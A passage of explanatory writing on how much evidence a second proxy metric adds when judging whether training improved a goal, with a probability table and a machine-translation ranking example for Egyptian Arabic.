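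It would be a mistake to conclude that a second proxy adds nothing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that training improved the goal. Each of two metrics rises in 90% of cases where the goal improved and in 40% of cases where it didn't. After the first metric rises, the probability of a real improvement is 69%. The result from the second metric then changes it by an amount that depends on how the two metrics' errors are related:

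| Relation between the errors | Probability if the second metric also rises | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 84% | 27% |
| Partly shared | 74% | 43% |
| Identical | 69% | This can't happen |

In the middle row, the second metric repeats 70% of the first one's false rises. It still provides evidence, but less than a metric with unrelated errors would. A second metric must also carry information about the goal. A coin flip carries none, even though its errors are unrelated to those of any metric.

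Logic therefore doesn't determine when to stop adding metrics, but practical considerations do. Another metric is worth adding if it tracks the goal and makes mistakes that the existing ones don't, and if the decision is important enough to justify the extra work. A sixth metric that ignored dialect would have done little to improve WMT's ranking for Egyptian Arabic. The bilingual native speakers who rated those translations were imperfect judges too, but they gave GPT-4.1 a score of 77.0 and gave the system that the automatic metrics ranked first a score of 3.2.
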